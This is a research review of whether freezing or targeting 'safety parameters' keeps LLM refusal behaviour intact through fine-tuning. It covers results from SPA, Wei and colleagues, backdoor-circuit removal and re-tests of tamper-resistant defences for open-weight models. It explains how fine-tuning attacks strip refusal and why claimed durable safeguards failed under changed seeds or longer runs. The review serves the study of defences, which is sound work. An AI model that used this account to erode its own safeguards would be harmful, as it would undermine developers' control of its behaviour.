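It's unclear which parameters the experiment trained. The paper's abstract describes excluding the safety circuit from helpfulness training, which would be a form of freezing. The method section describes the reverse, with the circuit trained and everything else frozen. If the method section is right, the model kept its safety behaviour even though training changed only the parameters a developer would want to protect.

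The results also don't include a comparison with tuning random parameters, so circuit tuning may have done less damage than LoRA only because it changed less of the model. Nor do they show how much more helpful the models became, and a method that barely changed the model would also preserve its safety and maths ability.

The team used the same technique to remove the backdoors they had planted, training only the backdoor circuit on clean data. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0 in both models and left 98.0% of Llama's parameters and 94.2% of Qwen's unchanged. Ordinary LoRA also reduced the success rate to 0 and left maths accuracy about the same, so the benefit of training only the circuit was a smaller update.

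### When freezing failed

The main evidence against protection comes from Wei and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat on 10, 50 or 100 examples while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. The unmodified model had an ASR of 0. The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning, in per cent, with the share of frozen weights across the top:

| Training examples | None frozen | 9.61% | 19.22% | 28.83% | 48.05% | 67.27% |
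|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53 | 52 | 40 | 38 | 34 | 23 |
| 50 | 91 | 92 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 85 |
| 100 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 89 |

The uneven percentages appear to be 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the attention and MLP weights, since the vocabulary matrices hold about 4% of this model's weights. If the team ranked the weights as before, even the smallest frozen set included the 2.41% whose removal had ended refusal. Freezing that set made no difference, so fine-tuning can remove refusal without changing the weights it depends on.

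Freezing helped noticeably only when the model was fine-tuned on 10 examples, and that benefit may have had little to do with which weights were frozen. A model with two-thirds of its weights frozen can change less in a few updates, and the experiment had no control that froze random weights instead. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism, but they didn't look for such pathways.

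They call this a fine-tuning attack, but the examples were ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Their result and SPA's therefore concern the same threat, accidental damage from harmless data, and differ in almost everything else:

| | Wei and colleagues | SPA |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 2 7B chat | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B |
| Training data | 10 to 100 general instructions | 2,000 to 4,000 examples of one task |
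| Share frozen | up to 67%, highest safety scores | 90%, all but the lowest ESI scores |
| Successful attack | no refusal phrase in the reply | full compliance, as judged by GPT-4o |
| Largest rise in ASR under protection | 94 points | 2 points |

The share of frozen weights can't fully explain the difference in results. When Qi and colleagues froze a random 90% of the weights, ASR on HarmBench rose by at most 11.4 points, far less than in Llama 2 with 67% frozen. The models, the data and the scoring must account for much of the gap. Fine-tuning on general instructions may do more damage than fine-tuning on news classification because it trains a model to answer whatever it is asked. Phrase matching is also a much looser test of a successful attack than full compliance. Testing whether SPA selects better weights would require running both methods on one model with the same data, frozen share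 and judge.

### Why a frozen weight can change its effect

A frozen weight keeps its value, but its effect also depends on its input, which other weights determine. Suppose a weight of 2 receives an input of 1 whenever a request is harmful, and the model refuses if the weight's output is above zero. The output is 2, so the model refuses. If fine-tuning the other weights changes the input to −1, the frozen weight outputs −2 and the model complies.

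Training can also leave the frozen weight's input unchanged and offset its output elsewhere in the model. If another neuron learns to contribute −3 to the total on harmful requests, the frozen weight still contributes +2, but the total becomes −1.

| Change during fine-tuning | Input | Frozen weight's output | Other contribution | Total | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | +2 | 0 | +2 | yes |
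| earlier layer flips the input | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 | no |
| another neuron opposes refusal | 1 | +2 | −3 | −1 | no |

Restoring the weight after training wouldn't help in either case, because its value never changed. The developer could also freeze the earlier weights that produce its input, but those weights have inputs that can change too, and the opposing neuron could be almost anywhere later in the network. Preventing all such changes means freezing nearly every weight, which leaves the model little room to learn the new task.

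Ordinary training won't necessarily take one of these routes. Training on harmful answers pushes a network to flip an input that matters only for harmful requests, because flipping it lowers the loss, but training on news stories creates no particular pressure to do so.

### What a guarantee would have to cover

A guarantee would be a limit on harmful behaviour that holds for every update in a stated set and every prompt in a stated set. Let $h(\theta, x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives a harmful answer to prompt $x$. For a set of updates $U$ and a set of prompts $X$, the guarantee would be

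$$h(\theta + \Delta, x) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \Delta \in U \text{ and every } x \in X$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number, such as 0.01. Freezing requires some entries of $\Delta$ to be zero but puts no limit on the others, and the example shows that this isn't enough.

In the toy example, limiting the size of the other changes would be enough to preserve refusal. If training can lower the input by at most 0.4 and nothing else can change, the input stays at 0.6 or above, the frozen weight outputs at least 1.2, and the model always refuses. Such limits are much harder to use in a deep network because changes can build up from layer to layer. If each of 32 layers could enlarge a disturbance by 50%, it could grow more than 400,000-fold. A bound has to cover this worst case even if it never happens in practice, so it would guarantee almost nothing about the model's behaviour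 unless the permitted updates were tiny.

SPA, Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment and *SafeSeek* give attack success rates after particular training runs, but no such bound. Those results may be enough for a developer who controls the training and can test each fine-tuned model before release, but they offer much weaker protection against someone who can choose the data and keep training.

Some defences come closer to the idea of a bound by training a model to stay safe when its weights or activations change slightly. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, write the general form of their objective as

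$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{c}(\theta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is a set of small changes, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is low when the model is safe and useful, and $\mathcal{L}_{c}$ is low when the model does well on ordinary tasks. Training searches for the most damaging change in the set and adjusts the model to withstand it.

This still isn't a guarantee, because the search may miss the worst change. Even a perfect search would cover only changes inside $\Delta$. If the defence covers changes of up to 0.1 and each fine-tuning step moves the model 0.001 in the same direction, the model reaches that limit after 100 steps, and an attacker who has the weights can take more.

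### How claims of durable protection failed

Researchers have tested such claims most thoroughly for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call a safeguard durable if changing the weights can't remove it, or if removing it that way is significantly harder. (Xiangyu Qi led this work with Boyi Wei, the first author of the freezing experiment. Weiwei Qi led the work on SPA.)

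They distinguish between whether a typical user will remove the safeguard by accident (the average case) and whether any adversary can remove it (the worst case). They argue that developers should say exactly which attacks a safeguard withstands, as the makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

Two defences have been re-examined. The first pushes a model's internal representations of harmful questions and answers towards random noise. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced it, reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The second removes knowledge about weapons and then trains the model against simulated attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced this defence, tested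 it with 28 simulated adversaries and claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

Neither claim held when the tests changed slightly. The original code for the first defence always presented the fine-tuning examples in the same order. When Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled the examples and repeated the attack with five random seeds, the results varied enough for the defence to fail. The second defence also failed with different seeds. Changing the training software, the fine-tuning settings or the wording of the test prompts could also make either defence look much weaker.

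*Representation Noising*, which introduced the first defence, reports some of this in an appendix. With one seed the defence held through three passes over the data, while with another it failed after a single pass at the same learning rate. A result from one seed is therefore poor evidence that a protection will hold, and many of the experiments on safety parameters report only one.

Zloczower and colleagues tested a simpler change by letting the attack run for longer. They surveyed fifteen defences, some of which try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, while the others try to make it lose its general abilities if it does. They then applied six of the defences to four models (Llama 2 7B chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen3 8B and Zephyr 7B) and fine-tuned each combination on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes. They used three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs.

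Every defended model was more harmful after fine-tuning than at release, by an average of 0.372 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. The defences delayed the damage but did not prevent it. In Llama 3.1, at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

One exception was VAA, which trains a model to withstand small changes to its weights and focuses more on the examples the model handles worst. It kept harmfulness low in Zephyr throughout. In some other runs, harmfulness rose only as general ability fell, so a defence that doesn't stop an attack can still leave the attacker with a less useful model.

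None of the fifteen defences freezes safety weights during later training, so these results don't directly test SPA or freezing safety layers. Such a test would be pointless for open-weight models anyway, because an attacker can ignore the freeze. A fine-tuning service could enforce the freeze, and the relevant test there would use harmful data and long runs.

Measuring safety throughout training would also help. *TamperTest*, a framework for testing open-weight models, does this. Qi and colleagues report SPA's safety only after its 1,000 updates, so their results don't show whether the small loss of safety had levelled off or was still growing.
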